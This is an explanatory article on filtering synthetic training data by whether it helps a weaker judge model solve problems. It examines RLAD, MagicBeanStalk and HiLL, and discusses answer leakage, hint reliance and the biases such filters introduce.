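# Filtering training data by whether it helps a weaker model, and the biases this introduces

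## What a data filter can measure, and which models are involved

Developers train large language models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other language models. It may be a maths problem with a worked solution, a programming task with tests, or a hint that points towards a solution, and it costs little to produce. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a human preference judgement at a dollar or more and one from a strong model at under a cent. Public datasets have grown accordingly, from about ten million tokens (word fragments) for Alpaca in 2023 to about ten billion for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025.

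Much of this output is unfit for training, and developers may discard most of it. *KARL* (2026), a project on training agents for knowledge-heavy questions, started one round with 13,882 synthetic question-and-answer pairs and ended with 1,218, a yield of 8.8%. Developers can choose what to keep by showing each example to a cheap, comparatively weak model and keeping it only if that model then solves more problems. To judge this method, readers need to know what it measures that other filters do not, and which model the weak one is being compared with.

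### How a model learns from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has already learned general language and trains it to reproduce a set of example responses, token by token. Training normally scores the model only on the response, as Lambert explains, so a model trained with hints in the prompt and solutions in the response learns to solve problems with hints. To teach it to write hints, the developer puts the problem in the prompt and the hint in the response.

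Reinforcement learning with checkable answers (called "verifiable rewards" in the literature) needs no example response. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the problem is to add up the primes below 20, an attempt whose final answer is 77 gets a reward of 1 and any other attempt gets 0. For code, the program runs unit tests, which compare the solution's output on known inputs with the expected output.

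A solver is a model attempting a problem, and each sampled attempt is a rollout. Rollouts on the same problem differ because models generate text with some randomness. The solver's success rate on a problem, which many papers call the pass rate, is the share of its rollouts that end in the correct answer. For example, 6 correct rollouts out of 16 give 37.5%.

### Four questions about one example

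A model might write an algebra problem in which two numbers have the sum 5 and the product 3, and the solver must find the sum of their squares. The model also supplies an answer, 19, and a hint, "Square the sum." Squaring gives x² + 2xy + y² = 25, and subtracting 2xy = 6 leaves 19. A developer can check whether this example is correct, suitably difficult, well written, and helpful to a solver, and an example can pass some of these checks and fail others.

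The stored answer is correct. If the writer had subtracted the product once instead of twice, the stored answer would be 22, and training would reward the wrong attempts. Such errors do occur. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a synthetic problem about a conference that sells 50 tickets, at 10 for students and 40 for everyone else, and takes in 1,000. The stored answer is 20 student tickets, but 20 student tickets and 30 general ones bring in 1,400, and no whole-number split of the 50 tickets brings in 1,000.

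In programming tasks, the tests are usually the weak point. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOSYN*, had a model write 16 candidate solutions and 16 sets of tests for each problem, then ran every solution against every set. Their best scoring rule rates a solution by the share of test sets it passes, and a test set by the average quality of the solutions that pass it minus the average quality of those that fail. An evolutionary search found this rule by favouring rules that agreed with human-written tests on a small seed collection. Finally, the method drops any problem whose tests do not separate the solutions at all. Training on the remaining 231 problems raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 16.5% to 24.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Training on the same problems with a randomly chosen test set for each raised it to 21.1%.

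The last step, which was meant to check the reliability of tests, contributed little, since putting back the 25 problems it had dropped gave 24.4%. Du and colleagues inspected those 25 and found that nearly all were too easy. *FLAMES* (2025) describes a more harmful case of a filter unintentionally selecting by difficulty, a "solvability" filter meant to remove synthetic problems that have no solution. When applied to MATH500, a set of 500 problems written by people, it rejected 30% of them, ranging from 14% at the easiest level to 49% at the hardest. Presumably a model that cannot solve a problem is also unreliable at detecting whether a solution exists.

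A problem's difficulty depends on which model is solving it. The sum-of-squares problem is trivial for a leading model and may be about right for a small one. Difficulty matters in reinforcement learning because common methods weight each rollout by how far its reward lies above or below the average for that problem. If all the rollouts succeed, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, estimated from perhaps 16 rollouts each. At a success rate of 20%, a fresh batch of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures about 97% of the time.

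Guo and colleagues favored problems that the model solves more rarely. In their system, GPT-4o writes problems from a task description, and a majority vote over 16 sampled answers determines which answer is treated as correct. The model they intend to train, Qwen2.5-7B, then attempts each problem 64 times. The filter ranks problems by success rate, lowest first but with never-solved problems last, and keeps the first 500. Training on these raised the model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, from 62.5% to 91.7%. Training on the whole synthetic pool gave 89.9%, so most of the gain did not come from the selection. On the four benchmarks where they made this comparison, the selected 500 beat the full pool by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

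Ranking by rare success has two weaknesses. First, a problem that the model solves once in 64 attempts goes to the front, but at the start of training a batch of 16 rollouts on it would contain both successes and failures only about 22% of the time. Second, a rare success can mean that the stored answer is wrong. If a solver mistakenly answered "20" once in 64 attempts at the ticket problem, that faulty problem would rank among the best. *SPARQ* (2025) found that the lower the solve rate of a synthetic problem, the less likely a stronger model was to confirm its answer. Fine-tuning on the harder problems still worked well there, so training seems to tolerate a fair number of bad examples.

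A human or a model has to judge whether an example is well written. "Square the sum" is short and clear and does not give away the answer, so it should score well. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score sets of hints from 1 to 5 against a rubric, then trained the same small model on hints from two different writers. The higher-scoring hints produced the better model, with a gain of 6.6% on the competition benchmark AIME24. This is some evidence that better-written hints are more useful, but comparing two writers cannot show that a rubric identifies which of one writer's hints are useful. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), which studied small models that try to correct themselves, gives some reason for doubt. It extracted keywords from the hints that preceded right and wrong answers and found hardly any difference in meaning between the two groups. Keywords capture meaning only roughly,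 though, and a careful reader might find differences they miss.

Finding out whether the hint helps requires running a solver with and without it. Here are invented counts for three solvers on the sum-of-squares problem, with 16 rollouts in each condition.

| Solver | Correct without the hint | Correct with the hint | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 16 | 13 of 16 | +0.44 |
| B | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 |
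| C | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 | −0.25 |

Solver A was computing the two numbers, (5 ± √13)/2, and making mistakes with the square roots, so the hint gives it a shorter method. Solver B could already use that method. Solver C makes the common mistake of treating (x + y)² as equal to x² + y², so the hint leads it to answer 25. The problem is almost equally hard for A and C, and a 20–80% filter would keep it for both, even though the same correct, well-phrased hint helps A and harms C.

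Correct text can also hinder real models. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model increasingly long parts of a reasoning trace as hints. For 68–75% of problems, success did not rise steadily with hint length, and extra steps sometimes turned a success back into a failure. Some of that fluctuation may be due to random sampling, but it fits poorly with the idea that adding correct guidance always helps.

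Developers often apply several of these filters in sequence. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) starts from a pool that excludes tasks a checker labelled defective, drops tasks whose descriptions a model rated as underspecified, and sorts the rest by success over eight rollouts. These steps measure correctness, clarity of the description and difficulty, but not whether training on an example improves a solver. The filters of Guo and colleagues and Du and colleagues don't measure that either.

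### Uplift

The quantity in the last column of the table is uplift. For a solver M, an example h and a problem x:

uplift(M, h, x) = P(M solves x with h in the prompt) − P(M solves x without h)

A filter can't observe these probabilities directly, so it estimates each from the success rate over several rollouts and subtracts one rate from the other. If the example is meant to help with several problems, the filter averages the difference over them. An uplift filter keeps the example when the estimated difference is above a threshold, often zero.

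Uplift lies between −1 and +1, and the solver's initial accuracy limits how high it can be. A solver that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, however good the hint. Across several datasets, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that correct hints helped most where solvers' initial accuracy was low and least on MATH-500, where it was already high. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, correct hints raised a Gemini model's accuracy from 68% to 87%. An uplift of zero may therefore mean that the hint is useless or that the solver had no room to improve.

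A large uplift is also ambiguous, because the formula does not distinguish teaching from leakage, in which the hint does the decisive step for the solver. The hint "The answer is 19" would produce more uplift than any hint that didn't give away the answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that writes out x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3). Either may raise the success rate, but the second is leakage.

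The formula also contains M, the solver, so uplift depends on both the example and the model solving it. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) measured uplift in reverse, by removing the hints from 40 human-written puzzles. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and by 15.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so both models clearly used the hints. However, the 4.5-point difference amounts to fewer than two puzzles, which is too little to show that the hints helped one model more than the other. *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the solver matters. It found that detailed hints from a strong model helped only solvers capable enough to use them.

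### Who writes, who judges and who learns

The author model, usually a strong one, writes the candidate examples. The judge model attempts problems with and without each example, and the filter uses its success rates to choose which examples to keep. The trained model learns from those examples. The solver uses the trained model's output. The solver is often the trained model itself, but if the trained model has learned to write hints, another solver may read them.

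In an uplift filter, the judge model only tries to solve problems and does not grade the example. Much of the literature uses "LLM-as-a-judge" differently, for a model that reads a text and grades it, as Gemini did with the hints in *Scaf-GRPO*.

One model can fill several of these roles. In Guo and colleagues' system, GPT-4o writes the problems, while Qwen2.5-7B attempts them for the filter, learns from the ones that remain and takes the final tests. Their filter measures difficulty, not uplift, but the system shows that "weaker" depends on which models are compared. Qwen2.5-7B is weaker than GPT-4o but not weaker than the model being trained, because at the start of training it is that model.

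"A weaker judge" can therefore mean one weaker than the author or one weaker than the trained model. A judge weaker than the author may be unable to follow what the author wrote, as solver C was. A judge weaker than the trained model may have different gaps in its knowledge, and so may value hints that the trained model does not need. A judge can also be weaker than the author but stronger than the trained model. It is then more likely to resemble solver B and reject a hint as useless because it already knows what the trained model has yet to learn. In *RLAD*, GPT-4.1-mini checks hints written by o4-mini, and the solver that uses them is built on Qwen3-1.7B, so the judge is very probably stronger than the solver there too.

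Suppose a filter works well when a small judge selects a strong author's examples for an equally small trained model. This would show that the judge can make use of the author's text, but not whether it could choose data for a much larger model, where a cheap judge would save the most money. Research on whether small models can predict what will be good data for large ones is more relevant to that question. But a small model that predicts well for a large one might still be unable to follow hints from an author far stronger than itself.

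## How the filter works in two published systems

RLAD (Qu et al.) uses the simplest form of uplift filter to choose hints for training. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar et al., 2026) applies a similar test to worked examples that a strong model wrote to help with one hard problem. The two systems differ greatly in how they use the text that passes, so a filtering mistake has different consequences in each.

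### RLAD

RLAD (Qu et al., ICLR 2026) trains two models. The first reads a problem and writes a short strategic hint, called an "abstraction". The second reads the problem and the hint and writes a solution.

In one competition problem, the solver must find the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. RLAD's trained hint generator suggested describing each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. The least common multiple is 2025 exactly when, for each prime, the largest exponent in the subset equals the exponent in 2025. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the subset needs at least one divisor containing 3⁴ and at least one containing 5². The solver still has to count these subsets, which make up 27,904 of the 32,768 possible subsets, so the probability is 109/128.

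Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so it would have been a poor way to teach a small model to write such hints on its own. Qu and colleagues therefore started with supervised fine-tuning on hints from a stronger model, using the filter to choose the hints.

To generate candidate hints, the researchers had models from the Qwen3 family attempt each problem, then had o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, summarise the attempts. The summaries can include a technique that tends to work or a recurring mistake. One hint in the appendix is to note which values would make a denominator zero and reject them at the end. The researchers discarded hints that leaked the answer.

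They count a hint as good if it satisfies an inequality, Equation 1 in the paper, which in simplified notation is:

E[Acc(ỹ, y*) | x, z] > E[Acc(ỹ, y*) | x]

Here x is the problem, z is the hint, y* is the correct answer and ỹ is a solution sampled from the solver. Acc is 1 if the solution ends in the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the solutions the solver might write. Each side is therefore the solver's probability of success, and the inequality means the hint's uplift is above zero.

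The solver in this definition is the model that will eventually use the hints. For the filter, the group used GPT-4.1-mini instead and dropped any hint that did not raise that model's success rate. Qu, Singh and colleagues call GPT-4.1-mini a "weaker solution generator" in an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Discover Abstractions for LLM Reasoning*.

The group then fine-tuned the hint generator on the hints that passed, going through them five times before reinforcement learning began.

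From then on, the reward came from the solver that RLAD actually trains, which starts out as Qwen3-1.7B. The reward for a hint is the solver's success rate with that hint in the prompt:

r(x, z) = E[Acc(ỹ, y*) | x, z]

This reward is only the left-hand side of Equation 1. In their introduction, Qu and colleagues say the generator is rewarded for the improvement in accuracy, but the formula doesn't subtract a baseline. Suppose a confusing hint lowers the solver's success on an easy problem from 90% to 85%, while a good hint raises its success on a hard problem from 10% to 40%. An uplift filter would drop the confusing hint and keep the good one, but under this formula the confusing hint earns a reward of 0.85 and the good one only 0.40.

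The missing baseline doesn't affect how two hints for the same problem compare, because the same number would be subtracted from both. Whether it does any harm in RLAD depends on how training weighs hints for different problems against each other, which the paper's pseudocode doesn't specify.

The solver could also have learned to ignore the hints. To prevent this, the group mixed in problems without hints and gave every solution to them a reward of zero, right or wrong. A penalty for drifting from the original model kept the solver's solutions to these problems roughly unchanged, so the solver had to use the hints to increase its reward. Computing the hint generator's reward meant running the solver on each new hint. This took too much computation to do continuously during training, so the group trained the hint generator in offline batches.

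Qu and colleagues' paper and its appendix do not report how many times GPT-4.1-mini attempted each problem, how many hints o4-mini wrote, or what share of those hints passed. The filter is hard to judge without these figures. The appendix lists 16 samples per prompt for reinforcement learning, and the main text lists 16 samples for a leakage check, but neither figure describes the filter.

They give no threshold either, though their wording suggests that any increase was enough. If so, the number of rollouts matters a great deal. With 16 in each condition, a hint could pass by raising the number of successful rollouts from 5 to 6. With 4 in each condition, the smallest possible increase is 25 percentage points, and one lucky rollout can produce it.

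RLAD does not compare its hint generator with one trained on the unfiltered hints. Its experiments on design choices cover only how problems are ordered by difficulty and how prompts without hints are treated. Its gains over ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore be attributed only to the whole system, and the filter may have contributed a lot or very little.

### MagicBeanStalk

Lu and colleagues set out to address a shortage of problems useful for reinforcement learning. They pooled about 78,000 openly available maths problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of them. It solved most of the others every time and failed 6.3% every time, and neither kind provides a training signal.

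However, the problems that the model always fails show what it cannot yet do. The group has strong models use them to write new problems that require the same reasoning but are easy enough for the trained model to solve.

The system first obtains a correct solution to the seed. A pool of strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, attempts the problem until one reaches the known answer. The system uses several models because they fail on different problems. In a pilot with 98 hard seeds, the best single model solved only 59 at the first attempt.

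A strong model then identifies the skills that the solution requires and writes up to three easier subproblems that teach them, each with an answer and a worked solution. If the seed were the problem about the divisors of 2025, one subproblem might be to count the subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} that contain an even number. Another might be to find the least common multiple of 12 and 90 from their prime factors. (These two are invented for illustration.)

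The strong models check that each subproblem has a correct answer, but a correct subproblem may still be useless for solving the seed. Lu and colleagues therefore run what they call an effectivity test. They show the solved subproblems to a weaker model, a "student", and ask it to solve the original problem. A split passes if, for at least one student S that they evaluate on problem p,

acc(S, p with the solved subproblems) > acc(S, p)

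where acc is the share of eight rollouts that end in the correct answer. This is again an uplift above zero. The students are the judge models, and the text under test is a set of worked examples.

The group ranks the pool of students by strength, runs them from weakest to strongest, and selects the strongest one that never solves the problem unaided. Students with a solve rate of zero have the most room to improve, and the strongest of them presumably has the best chance of following the worked examples. Because the chosen student starts at zero, one correct rollout out of eight is enough for a pass.

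The rule also means the judge is not always weaker than the trained model. The trained model, gpt-oss-120b, is in the pool of students, so when it fails a seed in all eight rollouts, the rule would select it or a stronger student. On easier seeds, where gpt-oss-120b sometimes succeeds, the rule would select a weaker student. Lu and colleagues do not name the rest of the pool or explain which student they use when even the weakest one sometimes succeeds.

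If no student improves, the group gives the strong model its failed split and has it try again, up to three times. If every retry fails, the group drops the problem. If a split passes, the group splits and tests each subproblem in the same way, to a depth of three. The result is a tree with the seed at the top and the easiest subproblems at the bottom.

The group builds new training problems from the bottom of this tree up. For each of the lowest subproblems, a strong model writes harder variants, and the group discards any that the weakest student solves more than 80% of the time. The strong model then combines the remaining variants into a new parent problem, using the original tree as a pattern. The group discards the parent problem if the weakest student solves it in more than five of eight rollouts (62.5%). The process repeats up the tree until it produces a new top problem.

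Finally, gpt-oss-120b attempts that problem eight times. The group keeps the problem only if one to seven attempts are correct and at least one correct solution finishes within the length limit used in training. Passing the effectivity test does not replace this check.

### Evidence that the worked examples help

The 98-seed pilot gives reason to expect the effectivity test to find helpful subproblems. Lu and colleagues chose problems on which every rollout of the model they meant to train had finished normally with a wrong answer, so the failures were not due to the model running out of space. With one solved subproblem added to the prompt, the model solved 78 of the 98 seeds at least once, and its mean accuracy across all 98 rose from 0% to 46.9%. This works out to about 59% on the 78 alone.

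Luck can explain little of this. A model may fail a problem eight times and then solve it on the ninth attempt without help. The group later measured how often this happens, using a different set of about 1,250 seeds that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight rollouts. The model solved 9.5% of these seeds at least once in eight fresh rollouts, and only 1.7% of the rollouts were correct. The pilot figures are far higher. The group had also used only the first subproblem written for each seed, so they could not have picked subproblems that happened to work.

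Leakage is harder to rule out, because the strong model could see a full solution to the seed when it wrote each subproblem. A language model then checked that each subproblem did not explicitly reveal that solution, but a subproblem could pass this check and still contain the seed's one difficult step.

The pilot also had two advantages over the effectivity test. It used one subproblem, where the test uses up to three, and its solver was always the trained model rather than a weaker student. In a small check of the test, only 6 of 22 splits passed, although the strong models had confirmed that all 22 were correct. With so few splits, the underlying pass rate could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 48%, which is still well below the pilot's 80%.

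Lu and colleagues do not discuss this difference. The 22 splits may have been worse, or the problems harder. Weaker students may also have been unable to follow examples that would have helped gpt-oss-120b, in which case the test removed good material. The number of splits removed doesn't show whether the 16 that failed would have led to worse training problems.

The full MagicBeanStalk pipeline produced at least one usable training problem for 74.7% of the roughly 1,250 hard seeds. Asking a strong model directly for new problems based on each seed did so for 43.8%, but this method uses far fewer tokens per attempt. In a test on 64 seeds that gave the direct method at least as many tokens as MagicBeanStalk, it found a problem of suitable difficulty for 56 seeds, compared with 48 for MagicBeanStalk.

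MagicBeanStalk kept its lead only when the problem also had to be new and use the seed's reasoning, where it led by 28 seeds to 13. Its extra steps therefore seem to improve the problems' content more than their difficulty. It is unknown how much of that improvement comes from the effectivity test and how much from building problems up from parts.

### What each system trains on

In RLAD, the model learns to write the text that passes the filter. In MagicBeanStalk, the subproblems and their worked solutions are scaffolding that the trained model never imitates. The model instead learns by attempting the new problems and having its final answers checked.

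| | RLAD | MagicBeanStalk |
|---|---|---|
| Text under test | A strategic hint | Up to three solved subproblems |
| Author model | o4-mini | A pool of strong models |
| Judge model | GPT-4.1-mini | The strongest student that never solves the problem unaided |
| Condition for passing | Higher success rate, over an unreported number of rollouts | Higher success rate for any evaluated student over 8 rollouts, with up to three retries |
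| Training data | The hints that passed | New problems modelled on the splits that passed |
| Later check | Reward from the solver in reinforcement learning | 1–7 correct out of 8 rollouts by the trained model |

If RLAD's filter keeps a useless hint by chance, that hint becomes an example for the hint generator to copy. Reinforcement learning can correct this later, because its reward comes from the solver that will use the hints. If the filter instead removes every hint of some useful kind, reinforcement learning can't easily bring that kind back, because the generator may rarely write such hints and only the hints it writes can earn a reward.

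When the filter in MagicBeanStalk wrongly passes a useless split, the next stage uses that split as the pattern for new problems. The last check measures only how difficult a problem is for gpt-oss-120b, so it catches problems that are too easy or too hard but not those that have lost the seed's reasoning.

Problems of that kind, or ones too close to the seed, appear to be common. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 grade 300 of the finished maths problems from 1 to 5 on how well they preserved the seed's reasoning and, separately, on novelty. Only 19.7% scored at least 4 on both, compared with 3.0% for the direct method. The pipeline is a clear improvement, but most of its problems still fall short of the group's aim. The finished problems may still be useful for training, since a model can learn something from them other than what the seed required.

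### The argument for the filter

Neither group sets out a general case for choosing data by a weaker model's uplift. A developer who does so is relying on roughly this argument:

1. An example that helps a solver when it is in the prompt is also valuable for training.
2. A few rollouts are enough to measure that help.
3. Examples that help the judge model also help the stronger model for which the data is meant.
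4. The errors that remain do not distort what the trained model learns.
5. The gain from better data exceeds the cost of running the filter.

If all five premises hold, the developer should use the filter. The premises can fail separately, and the two systems depend on them to different degrees.

RLAD needs only a mild version of the first premise. Its hint generator learns to write text for a solver's prompt, so the filter measures nearly what the generator should achieve. The premise is more doubtful when a developer trains a solver on its own successful attempts with hints and then expects it to solve problems without them. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a hint can produce successes just by making the problem easier, and training on those attempts may not help the solver once the hint is gone. MagicBeanStalk extends the premise in a different way, by assuming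 that splits which help in the prompt are good patterns for new problems.

MagicBeanStalk reports the details needed to assess the second premise. It uses eight rollouts, one success can be enough for a split to pass, and each retry gives a useless split another chance. The premise can't be assessed for RLAD because the rollout count is missing.

A cheap judge is appealing mostly because of the third premise, but neither system tests that premise under demanding conditions. In RLAD, the judge is very probably stronger than the model that uses the hints. In MagicBeanStalk, the model being trained may itself judge the hardest problems, and it always makes the final check. Neither system is therefore a precedent for using a small model to choose data for a much larger one.

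The fourth premise can fail even when the filter measures uplift accurately. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini gains more from detailed recipes than from brief strategic remarks. Each recipe that passes may be a good hint, but the hint generator will be trained mostly on recipes and may learn to write little else, even for solvers that would do better with a remark.

As for the fifth, testing can become a large part of the work. A complete MagicBeanStalk tree, with three subproblems at every split and a depth of three, contains 13 splits. At eight rollouts per split, a single student needs 104 attempts with the worked examples in the prompt, not counting retries or the attempts that establish the student's starting rate. The developer could have spent the same computation generating more candidates or training for longer, so filtering has to produce better results than those alternatives as well as better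 results than the unfiltered data.

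## Whether help in the prompt means help from training

The filter tests examples by putting them in a prompt, but a trained model usually has to answer without those examples in its prompt. The filter is therefore useful only if help in the prompt predicts lasting help from training. This prediction fails most clearly for hints that give away the answer.

### Hints that give away the answer

In the sum-of-squares problem, "Square the sum" gave solver A an uplift of 0.44. "The answer is 19" would presumably give an uplift of 0.63 by making every rollout succeed, but fine-tuning on those rollouts would mostly train the solver to copy a number from its prompt.

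To catch hints that leak the answer, Qu and colleagues showed a model each hint in RLAD without the problem, sampled 16 responses and checked that none was correct. This check would catch "The answer is 19", but it might miss a vaguer leak. If a model can guess the answer from the hint alone 10% of the time, all 16 responses will still be wrong about 19% of the time.

Even with unlimited samples, the check would only catch answers that a model can recover from the hint alone. Suppose the hint is "x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, so square the given sum and subtract twice the given product." A model that sees only this hint can't reach 19 because it doesn't know the sum or the product, but once it sees the problem, it only has to work out 25 − 6. The hint supplies all the algebra and still passes. Qu and colleagues also instructed the hint writer not to reveal solutions and had a language model look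 for the answer in each hint, but this hint doesn't contain the answer. They note a related weakness in their reward, which is high for a hint writer that solves the problem itself.

The idea of testing a text without its problem comes from research on explanations. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps an observer, the small language model T5, to predict that answer. An explanation can help trivially by restating the answer. In one example, the question is what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard, the answer is "exhaustion", and the explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

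Hase and colleagues class an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. They then measure the explanations' uplift separately in the two groups and give each group equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average uplift of leaking explanations + average uplift of non-leaking ones)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak and have an average uplift of 0.20, while the other 10 mislead the observer and have an average uplift of −0.10. The plain average is 0.17, but the adjusted score is only 0.05. Something similar happened with one of the tested models. Given its explanations, the observer predicted 93.7% of the model's answers on a task about pairs of sentences, but the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead.

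Qu and colleagues threw leaking texts away, but Hase and colleagues kept them. Hase and colleagues argue that leaking does not make an explanation bad, and they estimated that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on the other. Both datasets were multiple-choice, where a sensible explanation almost always points to one option, so the share should be lower for hints on maths problems. Still, a strict leakage check can remove good teaching texts along with bad ones.

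The observer can also miss many leaks. Three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples and judged that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking did leak. A weak model may fail to draw a conclusion that a better reader would draw, so a developer who uses one to find leaks should expect it to overlook some.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoided the problem by showing explanations to their student model only during training, while it learns to predict a teacher's decisions. They point out that explanations shown during the test could simply reveal the answers. For example, an explanation could highlight the first word of a film review whenever the verdict is negative and the second whenever it is positive, and a student that saw the highlighting would get everything right.

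In one experiment, the explanations were passages that people had marked as evidence for a review's verdict. A student trained on 600 reviews without these explanations reached 75.5% accuracy. When training pushed the student's attention towards the marked passages, it reached 81.5%, slightly better than a student trained on 1,200 reviews without explanations. But when the student had to predict the marked passages as an additional task, it reached only 75.2%. Testing the explanations in a prompt could not have predicted this difference, because the explanations were the same and only the way training used them changed.

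### Hint reliance

Training a model to evaluate every hint would take far too much compute. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to predict, with less compute, whether success with a hint will carry over to attempts without one. Its system, HiLL, trains a hint writer and a solver together. When the solver fails a problem in all eight attempts, the hint writer receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and proposes four hints. The solver then makes eight attempts with each hint, and the attempts with the best hint replace the eight failures in training. The solver gets no hints in the final tests.

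The difference between the hint "try factoring the left-hand side" and a hint that writes out the factors motivates the method. The solver could have tried factoring without the first hint, so it might have written the resulting solution anyway. Without the second hint, it is much less likely to write a solution that starts from factors it could not find itself.

Hint reliance measures this difference. For a solution τ written with hint h to problem q, it is

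ρ(τ) = log P(τ | q, h) − log P(τ | q)

where P is the probability that the solver writes exactly that solution. A value of zero means the solution is equally likely with and without the hint. The reliance of the hint itself, written ρ below, is the average of this value over the correct solutions that the solver writes with the hint.

The paper connects this quantity to success rates. Let p_h be the solver's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. The probability of writing a particular correct solution equals the probability of being correct at all, multiplied by the probability of that solution among the correct ones. This holds with the hint and without it:

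P(τ | q, h) = p_h × P(τ | q, h, correct)

P(τ | q) = p × P(τ | q, correct)

Dividing one line by the other, taking logarithms and averaging over the correct solutions written with the hint gives

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it compares the solver's correct solutions with the hint to its correct solutions without it. Because D is never negative, ρ is at least log(p_h / p), which rearranges to

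p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ)

If the solver succeeds half the time with a hint and the hint's reliance is 2, then the solver's success rate without the hint, p, is at least 0.5 × e⁻² ≈ 0.068.

The word "already" limits what this proves, because both success rates are for the solver before it trains on these solutions. The derivation does not include the training step. A developer can estimate p by running the solver without the hint, which HiLL has just done, and all eight attempts failed. The paper describes low reliance as a stronger guarantee of transfer. It is reasonable to hypothesize that training on low-reliance solutions will raise p, but this does not follow from the inequality.

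The equation also shows that penalising reliance partly penalises helpfulness. For a given solver and problem, p is fixed. If p is 1%, a hint that raises success to 50% must have a reliance of at least log 50 ≈ 3.9, while one that raises it to 5% can have a reliance as low as 1.6. A blank hint has a reliance of zero. D is the part of reliance that the two success rates don't determine. If two hints produce the same success rate, the one with the lower reliance leads to solutions more like those the solver would write by itself.

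The inequality guarantees almost nothing for solutions of realistic length, because reliance adds up over every token. At only 0.05 per token, a 500-token solution has a reliance of 25, and the lower limit on p falls to about 7 in a trillion. HiLL therefore divides each solution's reliance by its length, which makes long and short solutions comparable but breaks the inequality. In the example with a reliance of 2, a 500-token solution would have a normalised reliance of 0.004. Putting this figure into the formula would give a lower limit of 0.498 on p, but the proof supports a limit of only 0.068.

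The measure also depends on wording. The group found that introducing a hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" increased reliance, because the solver then wrote phrases such as "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write without one, though the mathematics might be the same. HiLL's prompt omits the introduction, but a developer who compares hints by reliance would need to watch for similar effects.

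HiLL rewards a valid hint by multiplying two terms:

reward = [1 − p_h⁸ − (1 − p_h)⁸] × e^(−r / 0.3)

The bracketed term is the probability that eight attempts with the hint include both successes and failures, as reinforcement learning requires. In the other term, called the transfer weight, r is the length-normalised reliance, with negative values set to zero. Hints that break the format or that the system detects as leaking receive a fixed penalty instead.

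To measure the transfer weight's effect, the group also trained a version without it. The table gives average accuracy without hints, in per cent, on six maths benchmarks and on two tests of science and general knowledge.

| Solver and tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | HiLL without the transfer weight | Full HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, maths | 21.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, other | 33.1 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
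| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 41.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other | 47.4 | 49.2 | 51.0 |

Hints chosen without regard to reliance added 1.4 to 1.8 points. This is evidence for the filter's premise. A hint that turns eight failures into a mix of successes and failures has a positive measured uplift, and training on those successes improved the solver's performance without hints. The transfer weight added another 0.8 to 1.8 points, so selecting hints by uplift alone missed a comparable improvement.

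These differences are small enough to treat with some caution. The group tested each model every 50 steps and reported the best checkpoint, and it took the figures for ordinary reinforcement learning from another paper. Still, the full system was ahead in all four comparisons, and on the Llama solver, all three settings of the transfer weight that the group tried beat the version without it. Reliance also climbed steadily during training without the weight but stayed low with it.

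With the transfer weight, the hints also became shorter and contained fewer formulas. In one problem, a segment of length 1 slides along the x-axis, and the solver must find the path traced by the intersection of two lines through its ends. The full system's 18-word hint was to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. The version without the weight produced a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The solver succeeded in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one, so an uplift filter would have ranked the long one higher.

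A short hint can still leak the answer. Another problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides 33 and 21 and other sides 10 and 14. The full system's hint mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and a result "just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25, so the hint is slightly wrong but nearly gives away the answer. HiLL forbids hints that leak the answer, but the paper presents this one as an example of conceptual guidance.

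### Testing the solver on a different problem

A teacher can check whether a lesson worked by setting a new problem and taking away the student's notes. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) applies this idea to training AI tutors. The title is a term from education research for the choice between giving a student too little help and giving so much that the tutor does the work. Earlier work trained a tutor by testing a simulated student on the same problem it had been tutored on, with the tutor's messages still in the student's prompt. As with uplift, the tutor can score well on such a test by stating the solution.

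Macina and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that favours teaching over telling:

- **Transfer:** the student is tested on a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story but the same method.
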